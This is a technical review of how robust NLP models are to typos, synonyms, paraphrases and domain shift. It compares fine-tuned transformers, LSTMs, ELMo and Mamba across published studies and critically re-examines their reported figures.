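A synonym normally doesn't produce strange fragments. If "abstain from dairy" becomes "give up dairy", the tokenizer has an entry for every word, and pre-training has supplied a good vector for each. But "give up" also appears in sentences about surrender, failure and bad habits, so its vector differs from that of "abstain". The label stays the same only if the task head ignores those differences, and fine-tuning may have included few examples that taught it to.

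A paraphrase can change the word order, the grammatical subject or the length of a sentence as well as its words. It can also add a shortcut cue without changing the meaning much. "I could never give up dairy, because I like cheese too much" means roughly the same as the original hypothesis, but it contains "never", which is associated with contradiction in MNLI. A model that relies on this cue may change its answer even though it has good features for every word.

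Programs that search for harmful synonyms, such as TextFooler, combine many small shifts. Each synonym moves the features in a slightly different direction, and several replacements that each reduce the margin can together change the prediction, which a single random replacement rarely does. This helps to explain why the searches that Dong and colleagues ran against BERT did so much damage.

### Which edits do the most damage

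*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of many kinds of edit. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5, a transformer with both an encoder and a decoder, on the GLUE tasks. For BERT, they used fine-tuned copies from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They then edited the test data in eight ways. Changing characters did the most harm overall, followed by removing nouns and verbs. Swapping the gender of words had almost no effect.

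The robustness score is the accuracy on edited text divided by the accuracy on clean text. When characters were changed, BERT scored 0.84 on classifying the sentiment of film reviews but 0.67 on MNLI, where its accuracy fell from about 84% to 56%. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, it scored 0.43, which implies an accuracy of about 36%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Perhaps the typos stopped words in one sentence from matching the same words in the other, so BERT labelled most pairs as different.

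The researchers changed characters with a probability of 10%. If that applies to each character independently, a five-letter word has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one wrong letter, far more than in normal typing. Some readers might not have understood these sentences either.

The results also made GPT-2 look more robust than it was. On RTE, the small inference set, it scored 0.99 with changed characters, but its accuracy on clean text was only 56.7%. Guessing gives 50%, so GPT-2 would have scored 50 / 56.7 = 0.88 even if it had lost all its ability. Results on tasks like RTE, where it had barely learned anything, therefore don't support Neerudu and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-2 was the most robust of the three models.

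#### Fluent rewordings and misspellings

In 2025, Otmakhova and colleagues compared typos with fluent rewordings on the same tasks. GPT-4o made the edits, and people checked that the edited texts were correct, made sense and still had a clear answer. They tested three fine-tuned models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and five prompted ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1).

The table gives the average percentage of items where the model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In coreference, the model decides which person a pronoun refers to. In the dialogue task, it decides whether the last line contradicts the earlier lines. The "word choice" edits include synonyms, broader or narrower terms, idioms and some invented words.

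| Edit | Coreference: fine-tuned | Coreference: prompted | Dialogue: fine-tuned | Dialogue: prompted | Sentiment: fine-tuned | Sentiment: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 7.1 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Word choice | 5.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Active to passive | 37.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 5.2 |
| Casual style | 17.7 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Singaporean English | 19.1 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 4.9 |

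Fluent rewordings usually changed more answers than misspellings did. Changing active sentences to passive ones in the coreference task had the largest effect. "Billy beat Tommy" and "Tommy was beaten by Billy" describe the same event, but the second makes Tommy the subject. A model that tends to link a pronoun to the subject could therefore switch to the wrong person.

However, the edits also differ in size. A misspelling changes a letter or two, while a change of dialect can affect a whole sentence. The table therefore shows that models can fail on fluent text, but not that a fluent edit is more harmful than a typo that changes the same amount of text.

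The effect also depends on the information used in the task. When the task was to find the names of people, places and organisations, changing capital letters altered about 9% to 19% of the results for seven of the eight models. Capital letters are good evidence of a name, so the edit removed information that a reader would use too. In the sentiment task, the same edit altered no more than about 7% of any model's answers. Misspellings in the name task affected the prompted models more than the fine-tuned ones (6.4% against 2.7%), the reverse of the pattern in the table.

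Each figure for a single model is based on only about 100 edited items, so many of the smaller differences between models could be due to chance. For example, the 95% confidence interval for BERT's 35.8% on passive sentences runs from about 27% to 46%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also ran at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. Some of their answers would have changed if the researchers had repeated the original question, and the study doesn't separate this variation from the effect of the edits.

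Telling GPT-5 which kind of edit had been made didn't consistently help. Using a larger model helped more with misspellings than with some other edits. On school mathematics problems, misspellings changed 10% of the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 2% for the versions with 70 and 405 billion. Adding a negation, which often changed the correct answer, changed 22%, 17% and 18% of the results, respectively. The models' errors on those items are mostly failures to respond to the change in meaning.

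#### Typing errors in prompted models

Two studies from 2026 measured typing errors in more detail. In the French study by Yu and colleagues, the heavier edits changed about 5% of words when removing apostrophes and 10% when removing accents or adding typos. Averaged over all three kinds of edit, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Keyboard typos reduced accuracy the most, by 0.9 to 4.0 points depending on the model. Within each model family, larger models lost less accuracy.

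More answers changed than the small average losses in accuracy suggest. Under the heavier edits, Gemma 3 4B went from right to wrong on 5.3% of questions and from wrong to right on 4.0%, a net loss of 1.3 points. Including changes from one wrong answer to another, it changed its answer on 11.5% of questions. Some tasks were more sensitive than others. Typos in 10% of words lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on French NLI from 75.6% to 67.5%, although that result comes from only 160 questions.

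In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions by replacing, doubling or removing a letter. On MMLU, accuracy fell as the share of altered words rose. The largest drop from replaced letters was 10.6%, in Phi-3.5-mini. On MuSR, which requires reasoning about a story, Phi-4's accuracy fell by 9.8% with replaced letters, 6.9% with doubled letters and 7.3% with missing letters.

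Other models' scores barely changed or even improved on some tests. Gemma 2 2B scored slightly higher with typos on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten possible answers per question. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed no clear trend for any model. Kodavali and Singh suggest that typos matter relatively little when the questions are this difficult. Some of these small models may also have answered so few questions correctly without typos that their scores had little room to fall.

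They found no clear relationship between size and robustness, whereas Yu and colleagues found that larger models lost less performance. The French study isolates the effect of size better because it mostly compares models within one family, while models from different families also differ in their pre-training data. Kodavali and Singh think the Phi models were trained on few typos because they relied on artificial and filtered text. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the same model on different data.

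The drop that Suresh and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B looks unusually large. The model lost 15.7 points on MMLU with typos in only 5% of words, more than any model in LANTERN lost on the same exam with typos in up to half of the words. The pattern for GPT-4o mini is also strange. Its score fell 7.3 points with typos in 5% of words, which is one word in a 20-word question, but only another 6.1 points when the share rose to 75%. Something other than the number of typos may have differed between the clean and edited tests, so these figures are a poor guide to how much an ordinary typo lowers a model's score.

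#### Correcting the text first

Correcting the input before it reaches the model recovers some of the lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues ran the French questions through LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, and accepted only corrections that restored an apostrophe or accent or replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points under the heavier edits. It also introduced new errors. For Qwen3 8B, it fixed 83 wrong answers but spoiled 52 that had been right.

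The test also favoured the checker, because its rules matched how the researchers had created the typos. Real users also add, omit and swap letters. A spelling checker can't help with a synonym or a passive sentence, since neither contains a mistake.

### Whether fine-tuning itself reduces robustness

None of these results shows whether fine-tuning makes a model more fragile. Testing that requires comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, but comparing the drops in accuracy is often misleading. For example, a pre-trained BERT with a new, random task head gets about a third of NLI answers right by chance, with or without typos, so it appears perfectly robust. Typos can lower its accuracy only after fine-tuning has raised it above chance.

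Even when the original model can do the task, the result depends on the measure. Suppose a model has the following accuracy on NLI, where guessing gives 33.3%:

| Version | Clean text | Text with typos | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40% | 37% | 3 | 7.5% | 55 |
| After fine-tuning | 88% | 80% | 8 | 9.1% | 85 |

Fine-tuning seems to have made the model much more fragile if we measure the drop in points, and slightly more fragile if we measure the share of accuracy lost. But it seems to have made the model more robust if we use R, which counts only performance above chance. The fine-tuned version is still the better choice for someone who just needs correct answers, because it gets 80% right on text with typos and the original gets 37%.

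The strongest result in favour of fine-tuning comes from a 2026 study of language models that work with computer code, in which ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average relative loss in score from 78.2% to 12.8%. That is a large reduction, but relative loss also depends on the starting score. A model that falls from 10% to 2.2% loses 78% of its score, and one that falls from 60% to 52.3% loses about 13%, yet both lose nearly 8 points. If fine-tuning also greatly raised the scores on clean code, the models could have become much more useful without losing many fewer points when the code was altered. Code also has stricter rules than ordinary language, so the result may not carry over to typos and paraphrases in text.

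The comparison by Otmakhova and colleagues can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either. The fine-tuned models in their study have 110 to 220 million weights, while Llama 3.1 has 405 billion and DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion. The larger models also had far more varied training. If they change fewer answers, any of these differences could be the reason.

LANTERN includes some closer pairs, since several of its models come in a basic version and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Kodavali and Singh report that the fine-tuned versions were more robust in a test of instruction following. But the edits in that test changed the request itself, for example by asking for four different responses instead of two. The result therefore reflects how well the models follow a new instruction, and gives little evidence of whether they tolerate a new wording of the same one.

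Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 pairs of passages, each with a clean version and a speech transcript containing misheard and wrongly divided words. The training adjusted a small set of added weights so that the concepts active for the transcripts became more like the average for the clean passages. They measured how often the model's answers to questions about the passages exactly matched the correct answers before and after training.

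| Version | Clean passages | Transcripts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.0% | 49.5% | 10.5 points |
| After fine-tuning | 67.9% | 58.3% | 9.6 points |

Accuracy rose by almost 9 points on the transcripts and almost 8 on clean passages, so the gap between them narrowed by only about a point. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model getting better at the task in general, perhaps by learning to give answers in the expected form, rather than from greater resistance to transcription errors. Still, this fine-tuning didn't make the model more sensitive to those errors.

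#### Encoders and decoders on noisy Bangla

Some of the largest losses after fine-tuning come from a study of Bangla news, *Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026). It tests event detection, in which a model finds the word that indicates an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and chooses the type of event from a list of 40. The researchers trained four encoders and four decoders on clean news, then tested them on clean news, the same news with simulated typos in 10% to 40% of words, and automatic transcripts of news videos.

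The decoders were large language models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the task too. Because the study compares the two designs only after fine-tuning, it can't show what fine-tuning did to either. The scores average F1 over the event types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

| Model | Clean news | Transcripts | Typos | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
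| BanglaBERT Large (encoder) | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 14.6 |
| XLM-R Large (encoder) | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B (decoder) | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (decoder) | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 2.7 |

The encoders lost far more than the decoders, but XLM-R Large started so far ahead that it still had the best average on noisy text, at 59.2, compared with 56.6 for Gemma 3 4B and 54.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing the system with the smallest loss would therefore mean picking Llama over XLM-R, which was more accurate on noisy text. Part of the loss on the transcripts may come from their content, because they contain different sentences from the clean news. The typo test doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same sentences.

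The researchers also compared the effects of typos in different places, using the versions with typos in 40% of the words. When a typo hit the word that indicated the event, the decoders did better than the encoders, especially the larger decoders. When typos affected only the surrounding words, most of the differences weren't statistically significant, and XLM-R often beat the smaller decoders where they were. So the encoders mainly struggled to recognise the misspelled word itself. This fits the explanation that a typo splits a word differently and so shifts its features, since an encoder has to label the tokens that the typo has altered.

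Training on noisy text helped mostly with the same kind of noise. Adding transcripts with misheard words to the training data improved BanglaBERT Large by 11 points on transcripts but only 2 on typos, and XLM-R Large by 12 points on transcripts but only 1 on typos. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7 points on typos, but it also gained 7 on clean news, so typos still lowered its score by about as much as before.

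## Recurrent networks compared with pre-trained transformers

Before transformers, researchers mostly used recurrent networks such as the LSTM for these tasks, and typos and synonyms caused errors in those too. If recurrent networks were less fragile than fine-tuned transformers, attention or fine-tuning might be part of the problem. But fair comparisons are hard to find because the transformer usually has more weights, general pre-training, a vocabulary of word pieces instead of whole words, and higher accuracy on clean text. Any of these could affect its robustness.

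### How a changed word spreads

A simple recurrent network updates its state at each word with

h_t = φ(W·h_(t−1) + U·x_t)

where x_t is the vector of the current word, W and U are learned weights, and φ is a function such as tanh, which keeps each number in the state between −1 and 1. Changing one word changes the state at that step, and every later state depends on it. As long as the difference between the edited and original states is small, each step multiplies it by roughly W times the slope of φ.

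Suppose the state is a single number and a typo raises it by 0.4. If each later word multiplies the difference by 0.5, only 0.025 is left after four words. If the multiplier is 1.2, the difference grows to about 0.83. It can't keep growing indefinitely, because φ levels off.

In an LSTM, an edit to a word changes the network's state, and how much of that change carries over to the next word depends largely on the forget gate, which multiplies the old state. With the gate at 0.95, about 36% of the change remains after 20 words. The gate can't separate a typo's effect from useful information, so an LSTM that retains information from the start of a sentence well also retains the effects of errors there. Many LSTMs also read the sentence from right to left, so the edit changes the representations of earlier words too.

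In attention, an edit to one word can affect a distant token directly, without passing through the words in between. The edit changes the word's contribution to each token's weighted sum and can also change the weights. Suppose a token attends to five words, each with a score of 0 and a value of 1. Each word then has a weight of 0.2, and the weighted sum is 1. If an edit changes one word's value to 0, the sum falls to 0.8. If the edit also raises that word's score to 2, its weight becomes e² / (e² + 4), or about 0.65, and the sum falls to about 0.35.

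### The argument that attention limits the damage

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, argued that attention is the more robust design because a changed word has little effect on most of the scores. In one attention layer, the score between tokens i and j is

s_ij = x_iᵀ·A·x_j

where A is the product of two learned matrices. If an edit moves the vector of word j by Δ, the score changes by x_iᵀ·A·Δ. The vector A·Δ is the same for every token i, and a token whose own vector is at right angles to it keeps its old score.

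In a space with many dimensions, most vectors are nearly at right angles to any given one. If a vector has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. The theorem assumes that the word vectors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. It then gives

average size of the change in a score ≤ C·δ / √d

where δ is the largest possible length of Δ, and C limits how much the two matrices can stretch a vector. With d = 768 and C = δ = 1, the average change is at most 0.036, and at most 7% of scores change by 0.5 or more. (The published proof has a faulty step, since it gives a coordinate's average value as 1/√d when positive and negative values actually cancel to 0. The bound on the average size is still correct.)

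The theorem only weakly supports a claim about BERT. If C is 20, the bound allows an average change of 0.72, and the limit on the share of large changes exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Words with related meanings have similar vectors, so real vectors aren't spread evenly, and an edit that changes one score is likely to change others. The theorem also leaves out the changed word's contribution to the weighted sum and the scores it gives to other tokens. It covers only one layer, but in Hsieh and colleagues' plots for BERT, the change affects few tokens after the first layer and gradually spreads to the whole sentence.

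They argue that changing one word changes every later state of a recurrent network, but their argument includes no estimate of how much. Nearly every output of an attention layer changes too, so the size of the changes matters. When they replaced one word in sentiment reviews, the vectors changed by 83% of their original length in an LSTM and 56% in BERT. This BERT was pre-trained, however, so the difference may not come from attention.

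### Searching for damaging word changes

An experiment in the same study helps to separate the two. The researchers trained three models to classify Yelp reviews: an LSTM with an attention layer on top (90.7% accuracy), a pre-trained BERT (93.7%), and a smaller, three-layer BERT without pre-training (87.3%). A program then tried to flip each model's answer by replacing a word. The table gives its success rate on 100 reviews that all three models had classified correctly.

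| Word replaced | LSTM | BERT without pre-training | Pre-trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Any word, by a listed synonym | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Word with the lowest attention | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Word with the highest attention | 62% | 35% | 17% |
| Most influential word | 78% | 53% | 50% |

Random replacements almost never worked, so the other rows show the models' performance in bad cases rather than with ordinary errors. The BERT without pre-training resisted most searches better than the LSTM, although it was less accurate on clean reviews. This is the best evidence here that the design itself affects robustness. Pre-training seems to have helped against synonyms but made little difference when the program targeted the most influential word.

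The lowest-attention row contradicts the study's claim that attention-based models did consistently better, because the BERT without pre-training failed twice as often as the LSTM. The highest-attention row isn't a fair comparison. The LSTM's attention layer directly determines how much each word counts in the final sentence vector, but the program used attention from BERT's first layer, which is much less informative about the final answer.

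Many of the edits also changed the meaning. In the test on the most influential words, human raters agreed with the original label for only 52.1% of the edited reviews that targeted the LSTM, about what guessing would give, and for 68.8% of those that targeted BERT. Multiplying the success rates by these percentages suggests that the program changed the model's answer without changing a reader's roughly 41% of the time for the LSTM and 34% for BERT. This reduces the gap between the two models from 28 points to about 6.

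On MNLI, the program flipped 95% of the LSTM's answers and 75% of BERT's when it targeted the most influential words. With synonyms, the rates were much closer, at 63% and 56%. The researchers left out the BERT model without pre-training because it never learned the task well enough, so the MNLI results don't show how much of the difference comes from the models' design and how much from pre-training.

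They also compared an LSTM and a transformer on translation, neither of which had general language pre-training. One common typo per sentence lowered the LSTM's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 25.1 to 13.4, and the transformer's from 34.9 to 26.0. The LSTM lost almost half its score and the transformer about a quarter, which is again evidence in favour of attention. But the researchers trained the LSTM themselves on 453,000 sentence pairs and took the transformer from a public collection, so the models' training may also have differed.

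#### TextFooler

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, a synonym search that can replace several words in a text. They tested it on BERT, an LSTM, and a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. The LSTM and the convolutional network used existing word vectors trained on 6 billion tokens, but their other weights were not pre-trained. The table gives accuracy before and after the search on 1,000 texts per task.

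| Task | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDb) | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% |
| News topics | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% |
| Fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% |

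BERT kept the most accuracy on every task except SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions, and the search usually had to replace more words to change its predictions. Still, all three models ended far below chance. On SNLI, BERT ended at 4.0%, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% for two LSTM-based models. On MNLI, it ended at 9.6%, compared with 6.7% and 7.7%.

We can't infer much about ordinary use from scores this close to zero. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words, chosen at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the one-sentence reviews and 59.2% of the SNLI pairs correctly.

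The two designs also have different weaknesses. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the edited IMDb reviews that had fooled the LSTM, and the LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of those that had fooled BERT, so most of these reviews still contained enough evidence for a correct answer. On SNLI, BERT was right on only 59.3% of the edited examples that had fooled ESIM, an LSTM-based model, and ESIM was right on only 54.6% of those that had fooled BERT. An edit that fooled one model was more likely to fool the other on SNLI than on IMDb, perhaps because both models rely on the same few words in such short texts.

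### Misspellings and irrelevant text

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, applied the same fixed edits for every model instead of searching for damaging ones. They compared three large pre-trained transformers with two LSTMs that read in both directions: the simple MNLI model of Williams and colleagues and a stacked model that had won a 2017 competition. One of the transformers, XLNet, learned in pre-training to predict words in many orders.

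Three of the edits added words that shouldn't affect the answer. One added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, another added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the third added "and true is true" five times to the premise. The fourth edit misspelled one word in the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy on familiar genres, followed in brackets by R, the share of above-chance performance retained.

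| Model | Clean | "True is true" | "False is not true" | Long premise | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple LSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% (64) | 51.4% (49) | 49.7% (44) | 65.0% (86) |
| Stacked LSTM | 74.2% | 47.2% (34) | 39.5% (15) | 48.2% (36) | 51.1% (43) |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% (53) | 57.3% (46) | 83.7% (96) | 79.5% (88) |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% (67) | 60.0% (48) | 87.2% (96) | 83.5% (90) |
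| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% (55) | 59.0% (45) | 87.5% (96) | 85.3% (92) |

The transformers were more accurate in every column. The simple LSTM lost a smaller share of its accuracy than any of them when the hypothesis gained extra words, partly because its starting accuracy was low. Measured by R, it did about as well as XLNet and clearly better than BERT and RoBERTa on "true is true", but only slightly better than the transformers on "false is not true". On misspellings, it was about level with BERT.

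The LSTMs did worst relative to the transformers on the long premise. It adds 20 words, and an LSTM's running state has difficulty retaining earlier information while the network reads them. The simple LSTM also averages its states over the sentence, so the 20 irrelevant words make up a large part of the average, whereas a transformer can give them low weights. This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it.

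One misspelling lowered the stacked LSTM's score by 23 points and the simple LSTM's by 5, a larger difference than the one between the simple LSTM and BERT. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't determine how a network handles typos.

A model can also seem robust because its output stays the same even when the meaning changes. When the researchers replaced a word with its opposite, so that the right label was always contradiction, the simple LSTM labeled 13.2% of the examples correctly and BERT 64.6%. The LSTM often missed a real change in meaning, so its tolerance of harmless edits is less impressive than it looks. BERT could well have learned during pre-training that "failure" and "success" are opposites.

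Aspillaga and colleagues replaced each word in SQuAD passages with a real misspelling if they had one for it. The share of questions answered exactly right fell from 82.5% to 47.7% for BERT and from 60.8% to 19.7% for an LSTM-based model. Guessing would earn almost nothing on this task, so relative losses are a fairer comparison here than on MNLI. BERT lost 42% of its score and the LSTM-based model lost 68%. When they shuffled all the letters in every word, both models lost 93%.

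### A recurrent network with pre-training

Unlike these LSTMs, ELMo learned to process whole sentences in general pre-training. This 2018 language model uses LSTMs in both directions, so it can help separate the effect of pre-training from that of attention. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) compared it with the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on five tasks. The table gives the scores on clean text and the average over seven kinds of character edit, with at most one edit per text.

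| Task | ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 84.8 → 76.0 | 90.4 → 74.6 | 93.1 → 76.0 |
| Sentiment | 87.6 → 76.4 | 92.2 → 74.8 | 94.0 → 75.6 |
| Names | 90.2 → 80.0 | 92.6 → 80.4 | 93.3 → 80.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 80.7 → 71.5 | 82.5 → 72.7 | 83.9 → 73.5 |
| Answer selection | 85.5 → 77.7 | 91.6 → 79.4 | 94.9 → 81.5 |

ELMo lost the fewest points on every task, even with XLNet included, but it also had the lowest scores on clean text. On edited text, it matched or slightly beat the transformers on the first two tasks and trailed them on the other three. This is still a strong result for a model with 94 million weights, compared with 340 million for BERT, and it shows that a larger pre-trained model doesn't necessarily handle typos better.

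#### Words, pieces and characters

Moradi and Samwald suggest that ELMo tolerated typos because it builds each word's vector from its characters. "Discovred" shares most of its letters with "discovered", so their vectors can be similar. BERT's tokenizer may split the misspelled word into unrelated pieces. An LSTM with a fixed list of whole words usually treats a misspelling as an unknown word, which removes information but doesn't add misleading pieces. If recurrent networks and transformers handle typos differently, the cause may therefore be their vocabularies rather than their architectures.

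*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) tests the effect of vocabulary without changing to a recurrent design. It compares an ordinary transformer with one that builds word vectors from bytes, the units in which computers store characters. On multiple-choice tests where the two did about equally well on clean text, the byte-based model lost less accuracy when prompts contained scrambled, random or missing characters. When the whole prompt was capitalised, the ordinary model lost three times as much accuracy as the byte-based one. Much of ELMo's advantage on typos could therefore come from its use of characters. But the small GPT-2 that Suresh and colleagues trained on single characters showed that reading characters doesn't remove the problem.

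Vocabulary is a less obvious explanation for ELMo's results on synonyms. On question types, synonyms lowered its score by 9.7 points, compared with 24.7 for BERT and 19.9 for RoBERTa. It also lost the fewest points on sentiment and answer selection, but the most on names. Some of the synonyms were odd, such as "diam" for "diameter", so recognising parts of words may have helped here too. Each of these results comes from only 200 edited texts.

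#### Sensitivity to word order

ELMo was often more sensitive than the transformers to changes in word order. Rearranging a few neighbouring words lowered its score by 21.9 points on question types, 21.7 on sentiment and 18.2 on answer selection, more than it lowered any transformer's. On names, ELMo lost 21.7 points, about as much as BERT and RoBERTa but more than XLNet, which lost 17.9. On sentence similarity, it lost less than BERT and RoBERTa and only slightly more than XLNet. XLNet was the least affected on all five tasks, perhaps because its pre-training used many word orders.

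A large loss in performance isn't always a fault in the model, because some edits make the text nonsensical or change its correct label. In one study, 20 participants judged that only 39% of texts with deleted words, synonyms, negations or changed word order still made sense and had the same label. For the milder edits, which included all the character changes, the figure was 94%.

LSTM-based models read words in order, but tests by McCoy and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues showed that this alone doesn't make a network sensitive to word order.

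*Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) measured how easily networks detect noise. The study randomly gave each text one of two labels and added noise to some of the texts with one label, so a model could beat chance only by detecting the noise. On the study's detectability scale, a recurrent network scored 0.59 for shuffled words in film reviews, compared with 1.60 to 1.77 for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. It detected doubled punctuation better than all three, scoring 2.05 against 1.09 to 1.50.

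Across models and kinds of noise, noise that was easier to detect also caused larger drops in accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.82 in magnitude. Shuffling should therefore hurt this recurrent network less than the transformers, though this is only a prediction because the scores for individual models measure detection, not accuracy. Still, it suggests that ELMo's sensitivity to order came from something other than recurrence. Pre-training is a plausible cause, because predicting the next word requires using the order of the previous ones.

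### Unfamiliar kinds of text

Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, without editing any sentences, so their results concern changes of source, style and topic. The table compares two LSTMs, which differed only in their ready-made word vectors (word2vec or GloVe), with two transformers. Similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the other scores are accuracies.

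| Training → test | LSTM, word2vec | LSTM, GloVe | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity: image → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 79.8 → 43.1 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Sentiment: full film reviews → short ones | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.3 → 79.9 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Sentiment: short film reviews → full ones | 87.5 → 78.0 | 87.4 → 82.1 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
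| Sentiment: American → Japanese restaurants | 88.0 → 89.6 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 90.8 → 92.0 | 93.0 → 93.4 |

The transformers did far better on sentence similarity and when the models moved from full reviews to short ones. Changing the type of restaurant usually reduced performance only slightly for any model. In the second row, clean accuracy can't explain the difference between the GloVe LSTM and BERT-base, because their clean scores were only half a point apart.

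In the same row, changing the LSTM's word vectors from word2vec to GloVe reduced its loss from 26 points to 11, a bigger improvement than replacing the GloVe LSTM with BERT. The similarity task also complicates the comparison because the LSTM encoded the two sentences separately and then compared their vectors, while BERT could relate individual words across the pair.

Size and the amount of pre-training text don't explain the transformers' advantage well. BERT-large lost the same 4.3 points as BERT-base in the second row, and GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for BERT. It may matter more that BERT learned to interpret words in context during pre-training, while GloVe supplies one fixed vector per word.

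The LSTMs were also poor at detecting unfamiliar texts. The researchers gave film-review classifiers unrelated texts, such as newsgroup posts, and treated low confidence as a sign that a text was unfamiliar. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unrelated texts, the GloVe LSTM also wrongly flagged 85% of real film reviews, compared with 33% for BERT-base. Flagging texts at random to catch 95% of the unrelated ones would also flag 95% of the reviews, so the LSTM's confidence was barely informative.

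### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, got results that favoured LSTMs when they flipped some of the sentiment labels in the training data and left the texts unchanged. These results are about learning from mislabelled examples, so they don't contradict the tests with typos, synonyms or unfamiliar text.

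The table gives each model's maximum accuracy on correctly labelled reviews.

| Model | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, word2vec | 86.3% | 82.9% | 3.3 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 85.9% | 81.7% | 4.2 |
| BERT-base | 91.4% | 80.4% | 11.0 |
| BERT-large | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.9% | 88.7% | 6.2 |

The LSTMs lost the fewest points, but BERT-large and RoBERTa-large were still more accurate. But the appendix has a second set of figures in which these two models score only 72.5% and 69.8%, well below the LSTMs. No figure in the second set is higher than its counterpart in the first, so the first set may report each model's result on whichever of the two datasets it scored higher on. In that case, the large transformers handled wrong labels well on one dataset and badly on the other.

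The study's main measure also depends more on stability than on accuracy, because it divides the change in flipped labels by the change in accuracy. A simple model that added up word2vec vectors lost only 0.2 points of accuracy when 30% of the labels were flipped. It came first on this measure even though its accuracy was 80.5%, lower than either LSTM's.

### Newer recurrent designs

Recurrence has returned in language models such as Mamba, which has a running state but no attention. In simplified form, it computes

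x_t = A_t·x_(t−1) + B_t·u_t

where x_t is the state, u_t is the current input, and the network calculates A_t and B_t from that input. Unlike in the simple recurrent network, no squashing function is applied to the state. Mamba can therefore keep or discard old information depending on the word it is reading.

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, proved that small differences in this state don't grow exponentially. If two runs start a distance ε apart, the difference after N steps is at most of the order of

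ε × e^(Nζ), with ζ ≤ 0

With ζ = −0.1, the factor e^(Nζ) is about 0.37 after 10 steps and 0.14 after 20. With ζ = 0, it stays at 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a difference ever disappears.

The researchers wanted to know whether Mamba could safely run and train with less precise numbers, which save memory and time. Rounding produces tiny differences in almost every calculation. Replacing "cheese" with "chesee" produces a much larger difference in a few inputs, and it also changes the A_t and B_t that the network calculates from them. The theorem's bound on small deviations doesn't show that the final answer stays the same after such a misspelling. Some inputs can also cause a state-based model to overwrite useful information it stored earlier.

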